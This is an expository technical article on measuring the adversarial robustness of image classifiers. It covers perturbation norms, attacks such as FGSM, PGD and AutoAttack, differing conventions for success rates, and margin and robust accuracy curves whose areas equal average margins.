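# Margin curves and the area under them as measures of adversarial robustness

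## Adversarial examples, distances and attack success rates

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the same output when someone makes a small change to the input to alter that output. Researchers mostly test it with attacks, which are algorithms that search for such changes. They run an attack on a thousand or more test inputs and get a result for each. A margin curve summarizes these results in one graph. For each size of change, it shows the fraction of inputs that keep their label under every change up to that size. The area under the curve summarizes the graph as a single number.

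A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An image classifier's input is a list of pixel brightness values, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label. A decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. An adversarial example is an input that lies across a decision boundary from a given input but is so close to that input that both have the same correct label.

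Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a picture that GoogLeNet, a neural network for sorting photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the pixel values up or down by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints both pictures and notes that a human sees no difference between them.

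Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score adds εmn to it. This increase grows with the number of values, even though none of them changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.03 the score rises by about 0.92. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

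### The size of a change

The perturbation, written δ, is the changed input minus the original. A norm measures its size, and the general formula for a perturbation with n entries is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. At the extremes, ℓ0 (which is not strictly a norm) counts the entries that changed, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest change. Here are all four measures for two perturbations of an input with four values.

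| Norm | What it measures | (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The change that concentrates on two values is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ1, while the change that spreads over all four is smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The choice of norm matters for testing because a classifier that withstands changes spread thinly over the whole picture can be much weaker against changes to a few pixels, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A robustness figure therefore means little without a stated norm.

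The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change that a test allows. For colour images, the most common choice is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, so lets each stored value change independently by up to 8 in either direction. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

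A radius in one norm cannot be converted into an equivalent radius in another. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests models for CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes) at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 0.5 in ℓ2, and neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ limit, but the ℓ2 size of that change is about 1.74, far above 0.5. A change of half the full range to a single value is within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

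Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, observed that certain perturbation radii had become customary and that, to their knowledge, nobody had justified them. The norms approximate how noticeable a change is to a person, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, conceded that none of them measures this perfectly.

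### Two kinds of attack

A fixed-radius attack takes a classifier, an input with its correct label, a norm and a radius. It returns an adversarial example within that radius or reports failure. Most such attacks search the allowed region for the point that maximizes a loss function, whose value grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label.

A minimum-norm attack takes the same inputs except the radius. It searches for the closest adversarial example and returns the one it finds, along with its distance. Dong, Fu and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* that both search problems are usually too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. The distance found is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum distance, since a closer adversarial example may exist.

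Suppose a minimum-norm attack on one image returns an ℓ∞ distance of 0.012. This shows that an adversarial example exists within 4/255 (about 0.016), and therefore within 8/255, but not whether one exists within 2/255 (about 0.008). A fixed-radius attack at 8/255 would have shown only that one exists within that radius. The two types of attack have several names in the literature. Dong and colleagues write of "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations, while *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the attacks FixedBudget and MinNorm.

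Three fixed-radius procedures turn up in nearly every evaluation.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack that produced the panda example. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then in a single step moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors designed it for speed, not to find the closest adversarial example.

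Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves any value outside the allowed region back to the edge. It often starts from a random point inside the region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many such points to explore the region more fully. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) uses 100 steps of 2/255 at a radius of about 8/255, so a pixel value can reach the edge after four steps, leaving 96 for further adjustments.

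*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that testers do not have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients. An input counts as broken if at least one of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within ε.

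### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise an attack run over a test set at one radius ε. The success rate is the fraction of test inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within ε. Robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to ε. In practice, researchers report the fraction that it still labels correctly after the attack, which is never lower than the robust accuracy.

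Whether robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% depends on how a publication counts the inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and publications differ on this. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack at 8/255 finds adversarial examples for 450 of those 900. The other 450 stay correct, so the measured robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45%.

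Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs and treat the 100 pictures that were wrong from the start as successes that needed a change of size zero. Their success rate is (450 + 100)/1,000 = 55%, and the two numbers do add up. Dong and colleagues leave the 100 pictures out and divide by the correctly classified ones, which gives 450/900 = 50%. With that convention one has to multiply by the ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, to get back to robust accuracy:

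robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Confusing the conventions causes an error of five percentage points here, and a larger one when the classifier is less accurate. At a clean accuracy of 60%, a success rate of 50% among the correctly classified inputs means a robust accuracy of 30%, but a reader who subtracted the success rate from 100% would get 50%, which is 20 points too high. Papers can prevent this confusion by publishing the number of inputs in each group, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does with its "clean-correct populations". For its CIFAR-10 models, these range from 8,174 to 9,497 images.

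*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 test pictures, the model labels about 9,360 correctly, and it still labels 7,528 of them correctly under AutoAttack. The attack therefore succeeds on 19.6% of the correctly classified pictures, or on 24.7% of all pictures if the model's initial mistakes also count as successes.

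The disagreement about denominators comes from a disagreement about what counts as an adversarial example. Risse and colleagues call an input vulnerable if there is a wrongly labelled point within the allowed distance, which includes any input the classifier already gets wrong. A margin curve instead compares the new label with the classifier's original label, even if that label is wrong. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs but not on the 100 misclassified pictures in the example. Each of those is already a failure by the first definition, but by the second it depends on how far the picture is from the nearest boundary, which neither the 50% nor the 55% figure measures.

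### One attack, one radius

A success rate also depends on the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, after adversarial training, which hardens a network by training it on adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.04%. The robust accuracies below are the ones they reported at 8/255, and the success rates are calculated from them.

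| Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate, all pictures | Success rate, correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 43.04% | 33.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.88% | 42.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 52.49% | 44.1% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 55.72% | 47.9% |

The network is the same in every row. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by nearly 13 points relative to AutoAttack.

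The gap can be far wider. One defended classifier that Croce and Hein examined had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB failed on every picture, so the defence would have looked perfect if tested with that attack alone. The stronger of the two PGD versions brought accuracy down to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. The combined figure is lower than any single one because different attacks succeed on different pictures. Across 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original publication in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. However, AutoAttack's figure reflects only four particular attacks, and a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack,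 and that the number alone is not enough to tell which.

The radius matters at least as much. Risse and colleagues attacked a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured its robust error (100% minus robust accuracy), which was 38% at a radius of 1/255, 68% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. Depending on the radius, a correct measurement could make this network seem fairly robust or nearly defenceless.

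A success rate depends on the classifier, the attack and the radius ε, but most people use "robustness" to mean a property of the classifier. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2020) makes this a postulate: the definition of robustness may refer to the classifier and the classification problem, but not to any particular tool for measuring it. By this standard, the success rates of adversarial example generators are only a means of approximating robustness, not measures of it. They could approximate the distance from each input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. That distance does not depend on ε or on whether anyone attacks the classifier, but for a neural network an attack can usually give only an upper bound on it.

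## What a margin curve is and what shapes it

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A margin curve shows how margins are distributed over all inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed it together with a closely related curve. Earlier analyses had typically fixed one norm and one perturbation radius, choices that Göpfert and colleagues considered somewhat arbitrary.

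The starting point is two kinds of loss. Let f be the classifier, x an input drawn at random from the data, and y its correct label.

- The ε-adversarial loss is the probability that some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.
- The ε-margin loss is the probability that some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Their "robustness curve" plots the adversarial loss against ε, and their "margin curve" plots the margin loss. Both show the fraction of vulnerable inputs, so they rise from left to right. The curves below are one minus theirs, and fall:

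M(ε) = 1 − ε-margin loss = fraction of inputs whose margin exceeds ε

R(ε) = 1 − ε-adversarial loss = fraction of inputs that f labels correctly under every perturbation up to ε

M is the margin curve, and R is the robust accuracy curve. Tibo and colleagues also use the falling form of M, while Scionis and colleagues plot R and call it the "robustness–perturbation curve".

### Two starting heights

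Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and suppose we know every margin exactly. The numbers here are invented.

| Radius ε (ℓ∞) | Correctly labelled, margin above ε | Wrongly labelled, margin above ε | M(ε) | R(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 650 | 120 | 77% | 65% |
| 4/255 | 500 | 60 | 56% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 250 | 10 | 26% | 25% |

At ε = 0 the inputs are unchanged, so they all keep their labels and M is 100%. R starts at the ordinary accuracy of 80%. An input counts towards M(ε) if its margin exceeds ε, and towards R(ε) if its label is also correct. The gap between the curves is therefore the fraction of inputs that have a wrong label and a margin above ε. This gap starts at the error rate of 20% and can only shrink as ε grows.

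*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the robust error, 1 − R(ε), into natural error and boundary error. The natural error is the error rate on unchanged inputs. The boundary error is the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. R therefore starts at 1 minus the natural error, and the boundary error is how far it has fallen by ε. At 4/255 in the table, the robust error of 50% consists of 20% natural error and 30% boundary error.

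R tends to start lower for networks trained for robustness. Bunzel found that even the ten most robust models in each ranking have clean accuracy between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points below that of the median standard model. This loss appears in R but not in M, which starts at 100% for every classifier.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It has no decision boundary, so M stays at 100% at every radius. Tibo and colleagues postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, and they name the constant classifier as maximally robust. The constant classifier's robust accuracy curve is also flat, but at the share of inputs that have that label, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

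Something close to this can happen by accident. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255, and the training failed. The network's clean accuracy was 10.90%, and its robust accuracy was still 8.68% at 32/255. A network that gave nearly every picture the same label would produce such figures, and its margin curve would stay close to 100%. At 32/255 the failed network had the highest robust accuracy of the twelve models compared, so R can have the same problem if one looks only at large radii.

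*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sorts earlier definitions similarly. Definitions based on "prediction change", like M, compare the classifier's label for the changed input with its label for the original, while those based on "corrupted instances", like R, compare it with the original input's correct label. The paper also defines an error-region version, which counts a changed input only if the classifier mislabels it. If someone alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, labeling it "8" is not an error. For correctly classified inputs, this version differs from the other two only when the change alters the correct label.

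### Reading the curve as a distribution

Since M(ε) is the fraction of inputs with a margin above ε, the drop between two radii is the fraction of inputs whose margins lie between them. Where the curve is flat, no inputs have margins in that range. A steep drop means that many inputs have nearly the same margin, and a long tail means that a few have much larger margins than the rest. The curve crosses 50% at the median margin, and the area under it is the average margin. The same is true of R if inputs with a wrong label count as having a margin of zero.

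Ding and colleagues published enough points to do this for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained adversarially at 8/255. They counted an image as broken if any of 320 PGD attacks succeeded. They had computed most of those attacks on other networks.

| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy | Drop from previous radius (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.14% | – |
| 4/255 | 67.73% | 17.41 |
| 8/255 | 46.47% | 21.26 |
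| 12/255 | 26.63% | 19.84 |
| 16/255 | 12.33% | 14.30 |
| 20/255 | 4.69% | 7.64 |
| 24/255 | 1.56% | 3.13 |
| 28/255 | 0.62% | 0.94 |
| 32/255 | 0.22% | 0.40 |

The last column is a rough histogram of margins. The most common margins lie between 4/255 and 8/255, and a thin tail extends past 20/255. As with any attack, the true curve may be lower than the measured one.

The training method affects the curve's shape. In a separate experiment with the ℓ2 norm, Ding and colleagues trained a network adversarially at a radius of 2.5 and estimated the margins of 500 training pictures with a minimum-norm attack. After training, 37.8% of the pictures had margins below 0.05, while some had margins above 2.5. The 37.8% may include some misclassified pictures, whose margins were set to zero. A robust accuracy curve for these pictures would fall to about 62% by a radius of 0.05 and have a tail extending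 past the training radius.

Their explanation is that adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point within the training radius of each picture. When the boundary is farther away than that radius, this raises a lower bound on the picture's margin. When the boundary is closer, the worst point is already on the wrong side, and lowering the loss there may not move the boundary away from the picture. Margins that start small can therefore stay small. Ding and colleagues' own method, which uses each picture's estimated margin as its training radius, reduced the share of margins below 0.05 to 20.4%.

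One network's margin curve on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, has a plateau followed by a steep drop. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) tested the network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unchanged pictures, 88% at a radius of 0.3, and 50% at 0.34. The curve falls about 11 points over the first 0.3 and another 38 over the next 0.04.

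Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black (0) or fully white (1), so long plateaus are easy to get. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, which makes it robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. The resulting plateau is weak evidence that the model recognises digits well. The same paper shows pictures altered within that limit that a human would read as a different digit, but the model confidently gives them the original label.

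### The margin of a linear classifier

Unlike a neural network, a linear classifier with two labels has margins that one can calculate exactly by hand. For an input x, it computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the score. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero.

A perturbation δ reaches the boundary if w·(x + δ) + b = 0, which means w·δ = −(w·x + b). The question is how small δ can be. For any norm, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can therefore change the score by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖w‖\*, and some perturbation of that size achieves it. Setting this equal to the change that is needed gives

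margin of x = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 7.

| Norm for the margin | Dual norm of w | Margin | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (−1, −1) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (−0.84, −1.12) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (0, −1.75) |

The ℓ∞ perturbation changes both values by the maximum allowed amount, as FGSM does. The ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change on the value with the larger weight, because changing that value moves the score most per unit.

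Only the numerator of the formula depends on x, so changing the norm multiplies every input's margin by the same factor. In this example, the factor is 5/4 when switching from ℓ2 to ℓ1 and 5/7 when switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Göpfert and colleagues state as a theorem that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. Here M takes the same value at 1 in ℓ∞, at 1.4 in ℓ2 and at 1.75 in ℓ1. The theorem also covers the robust accuracy curve, since the norm doesn't affect which inputs the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. They state it for these three norms, but the formula gives the same result for any other.

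### Two constructed data sets

Göpfert and colleagues drew the curves for two artificial data sets from the literature on robustness and accuracy. In both, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task with one fairly reliable feature and d features that are almost useless individually. The reliable feature equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is y times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features cancels most of the noise and is more than 99% accurate if η is at least 3/√d.

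With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the linear formula gives this classifier's whole curve. The weights are all 1/d, so they sum to 1 and the ℓ∞ margin is the absolute value of the average. Across inputs, this margin has a mean of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Robust accuracy therefore starts at about 99.9% and falls to 50% at a radius of 0.03 and about 0.1% at 0.06. The same curve is 100 times wider in ℓ2, with its midpoint at 3, and 10,000 times wider in ℓ1, with its midpoint at 300.

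A classifier can instead use only the reliable feature, which is always exactly 1 or −1. Every input then has a margin of 1 in all three norms, so the three curves coincide. M stays at 100% and R at 95% until a radius of 1, where both drop to zero.

For this data set, no classifier's curve can have both the high start and the long plateau. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ, where δ is now the error rate, has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at an ℓ∞ radius of 2η. With p = 0.95, a curve that starts at 99% can be no higher than 19% at that radius, and one that starts at 96% can be no higher than 76%.

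Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argued that a trade-off can also come from restricting the type of classifier. In his data set, each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. Adding up all the features gives an accurate linear classifier when n is large. Its ℓ∞ margins cluster around 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 (Nakkiran's text has 0.01), so its margin curve drops steeply there. A classifier that rounds each feature to the nearer of −1 and 1 before adding them up is equally accurate and is unaffected by any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1. Its curve starts at the same height but drops fifty times farther out.

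The rounding step does not help in every norm. For a typical input with n = 40,000, the features that agree with the label outnumber the others by 800. The plain sum reaches zero after a total change of 800, which is its ℓ1 margin. The rounding classifier changes its label once about 400 features flip, and each flip requires a change of only about 1, so its ℓ1 margin is only about 400.

| Typical margin | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
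|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.02 | 4 | 800 |
| Rounding, then sum | 1 | 20 | 400 |

Rounding makes the classifier fifty times as robust in ℓ∞, five times as robust in ℓ2 and half as robust in ℓ1. A single stretching factor could not describe these changes, because the rounding classifier is not linear.

### Curved boundaries

Göpfert and colleagues used a parabola to show how the stretching theorem fails. Their classifier labels a point (x₁, x₂) by the sign of x₁² − x₂, so the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They placed a finite set of points, each at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary. The ℓ2 curve then drops from 100% to zero in one step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in several steps.

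Two points are enough to see why. The point (0, −1) lies directly below the lowest point of the parabola, and the shortest way to the boundary is straight up. That path changes one coordinate, so its length is 1 in every norm. The point (1.21, −0.46) lies off to the side, where the shortest way is diagonal: about −0.71 in one coordinate and +0.71 in the other. Its length is 1 in ℓ2 but 0.71 in ℓ∞ and 1.41 in ℓ1. If half of the inputs are at each point, the curves look like this:

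| Norm | M = 100% up to | M = 50% up to | M = 0 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The ratio between an input's margins in two norms depends on which way the decision boundary faces. If the boundary is flat, this ratio is the same for all inputs, so switching norms only stretches the margin curve and cannot turn one drop into two. If the boundary is curved, the ratio varies across inputs because the boundary's direction changes from place to place.

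Göpfert and colleagues also spread points continuously along both sides of the parabola at a constant ℓ2 distance, and again got curves of different shapes. When they arranged the points differently around the same parabola, the three curves were almost identical. Curvature can therefore make the shape of a margin curve depend on the norm, but it doesn't always.

Corners have a similar effect. A linear classifier with three or more labels has regions with several flat sides, and which side is nearest can depend on the norm. For example, the line x₁ = 1 is at distance 1 from the origin in both ℓ1 and ℓ2, but the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.2 is at distance 1.2 in ℓ1 and about 0.85 in ℓ2, so the first line is nearer in ℓ1 and the second is nearer in ℓ2.

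### How far the norms can differ

There are limits to the disagreement. For any perturbation δ of an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞

The margins of an input obey the same inequalities, and so the curves have a fixed order at every radius:

M∞(ε) ≤ M₂(ε) ≤ M₁(ε) ≤ M₂(ε/√d) ≤ M∞(ε/d)

The robust accuracy curves have the same order. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show it in the other norms. This is correct at equal radii, but people rarely test at equal radii. A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands all ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 must also withstand all ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but RobustBench tests ℓ2 changes up to 0.5. A classifier that withstands all ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009 (2.3/255).

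The inequalities don't cover ℓ0, and a classifier that is more robust than another under ℓ∞ can be less robust under ℓ0. The MNIST network with the long ℓ∞ plateau had a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary network. Under ℓ0 attacks, which could change a few pixels by any amount, its median was four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

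## Why the area under the curve is an average margin

If five inputs have margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, their margin curve is a step function, and the area under it is easy to add up.

| Radii | Height of M | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 20% | 0.10 |

The total area is 0.4, which equals the mean margin, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0)/5. This is because the area can be cut into horizontal strips, one for each input, with a height of 1/5 and a length equal to that input's margin. Adding up the strips is therefore the same as averaging the margins. The longest strip, from the input with a margin of 1.0, makes up half of the area.

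### From random noise to the margin curve

Tibo and colleagues reach the same area from a more general definition of robustness, which covers random noise as well as attacks. It starts with a perturbation kernel Q. For each input x, the kernel gives a probability distribution Q(·|x) over changed inputs x′. The basic robustness measure of a classifier f at x is the probability that such a random change leaves the label as it was:

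ρ(x) = Q({x′ : f(x′) = f(x)} | x)

Two more functions turn these probabilities into a score. H is an increasing function that sets how much credit a given probability earns, and G sets how much weight each input gets:

S(Q) = ∫ H(ρ(x)) G(x) dx

To cover several kinds or sizes of perturbation, one takes a family of kernels Q_λ with a probability density q(λ) and averages their scores:

S = ∫ S(Q_λ) q(λ) dλ

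Tibo and colleagues use two versions of H. With the identity, H(p) = p, an input that keeps its label under 99.9% of random changes scores 0.999, which suits random corruption. With the indicator, H(p) is 1 if p is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so the same input scores 0. This suits attacks, because an attacker looks for the 0.1% of changes that alter the label.

For the margin curve, let Q_ε be uniform noise in a ball of radius ε around x, let H be the indicator, and let G be the data density p(x). H(ρ(x)) is then 1 if noise shorter than ε has zero probability of changing the label. Integrating H(ρ(x)) weighted by p(x) gives M(ε), the probability that a randomly drawn input has this property. Tibo and colleagues use balls without their outer surface, so an input whose margin is exactly ε still counts. This affects the curve's height only at its jumps and leaves the area unchanged.

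Changing G or the distribution of x′ gives other scores. Setting G to 1 everywhere averages over the whole input space, where most points look like static. The result then depends only on the classifier. Restricting the noise to inputs with the same correct label as x gives a label-aware score. Drawing x′ from the data distribution inside the ball tests only changes that lead to realistic inputs.

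A probability of 1 implies "for all x′" only under an extra condition, because random noise almost never hits a single point. Imagine a classifier that labels one particular image "truck" and every other image "cat". Noise around a neighbouring image has zero probability of landing on the truck image, so ρ is 1 even though an adversarial example exists. Tibo and colleagues rule this out by assuming, for example, that f computes a continuous score for each label and picks the highest. If another label has a strictly higher score at x′, it also has a higher score in a small region around x′. That region has some volume, so the noise hits it with positive probability and ρ falls below 1. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous scores, so ρ could be 1 despite an adversarial example only if two labels tie exactly.

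### Exchanging the integrals

Write m(x) for the margin of x, and d for the diameter of the input space, which is the largest distance between any two inputs. The area under the margin curve is

∫₀ᵈ M(ε) dε = ∫₀ᵈ ∫ 1[m(x) > ε] p(x) dx dε

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this expression is negative, so the order of the integrals does not matter:

= ∫ p(x) ( ∫₀ᵈ 1[m(x) > ε] dε ) dx

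For a fixed x, the integrand in the brackets is 1 until ε reaches m(x) and 0 from there on. The inner integral is therefore m(x), or d if m(x) is larger than d:

= E[min(m(x), d)]

This is the expected margin, with each margin capped at d. The first integral adds up vertical slices of the area, and the second adds up horizontal strips, as in the five-input example. The cap matters only for a constant classifier, whose margins would otherwise be infinite, because no margin can exceed d if the classifier uses at least two labels.

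Tibo and colleagues take the input space to be a cube with sides of length 1. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the cube's diameter d is √3072, or about 55.4, in ℓ2 and exactly 1 in ℓ∞. Their general definition requires q to be a probability density, and a uniform density on [0, d] equals 1/d. Strictly, the score is therefore the average margin divided by d, although their formula for the area omits this factor. With the factor, an average ℓ2 margin of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would give a score of about 0.009. Including it does not change rankings within one data set and norm.

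### Counting the mistakes

The proof also works for the robust accuracy curve if misclassified inputs are assigned a margin of zero. R(ε) is then the fraction of inputs with a margin above ε, and the area under R is the mean of these adjusted margins. The area between the two curves is the error rate times the average original margin of the misclassified inputs.

The literature contains three conventions for misclassified inputs. Suppose the classifier mislabels the input whose margin is 0.5 in the five-input example.

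| A mistake counts as | Average |
|---|---|
| its distance to the boundary, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.3 |
| minus its distance, −0.5 | 0.2 |

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, used the plain distance four years before margin curves had a name, and noted that the result does not depend on the correct labels. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, set the distance to zero for misclassified inputs, as do Ding and colleagues. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, average plain distances in the full paper but subtract the distances of misclassified inputs in the workshop version. Two figures called "average margin" may therefore differ even for the same classifier and inputs.

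### Should robustness ignore accuracy?

The framework of Tibo and colleagues satisfies their postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy. A constant classifier has ρ(x) = 1 at every input, and since H is increasing, no classifier can get more credit at any input. The constant classifier therefore gets the highest possible score for every choice of Q, H and G. The area under its margin curve is d.

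In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, 5-by-5-pixel pictures each contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount, say 0.02, in the first class and darker by the same amount in the second. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels labels every picture correctly, but its ℓ2 margins are only 0.1. No error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin. A classifier that used the direction of the line could have margins more than ten times as large, because the nearest picture of the other class is about 2.8 away. Both classifiers would have the same accuracy, and only the margins would show that the first relies on a barely visible difference in brightness.

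The argument against the postulate is that nobody wants a constant classifier. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define both the margin curve, which they call "robustness" at a radius, and the robust accuracy curve, which they call "astuteness". They argue that astuteness is the better metric for anyone who cares about both robustness and accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also gives maximum astuteness as the goal of robust classification. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) aims for larger margins only where they do not reduce accuracy.

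The area under R has the same problem. A constant classifier gets 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, and in ℓ∞ each of those has a capped margin of 1. Its average margin is therefore 0.1, or 25.5/255, even with its mistakes counted as zero. That is about three times the area for the network that Ding and colleagues trained adversarially at 8/255, which is about 8.1/255 if its published points are joined with straight lines. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved a similar result for an average of radii that come from proofs instead of attacks.

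Either area can mislead when read without the ordinary accuracy. This is easier to see for the area under M, which contains no information about accuracy. In their experiment, Tibo and colleagues compared areas only between networks with similar accuracy.

### A lower bound on robust accuracy

Accuracy and the margin curve together give a guarantee. Suppose that no perturbation up to ε changes an input's correct label. An input can then fail the robust accuracy test in two ways: the classifier mislabels it from the start, or its margin is at most ε. The fraction that fails is no larger than the sum of these two fractions, so

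R(ε) ≥ accuracy − (1 − M(ε))

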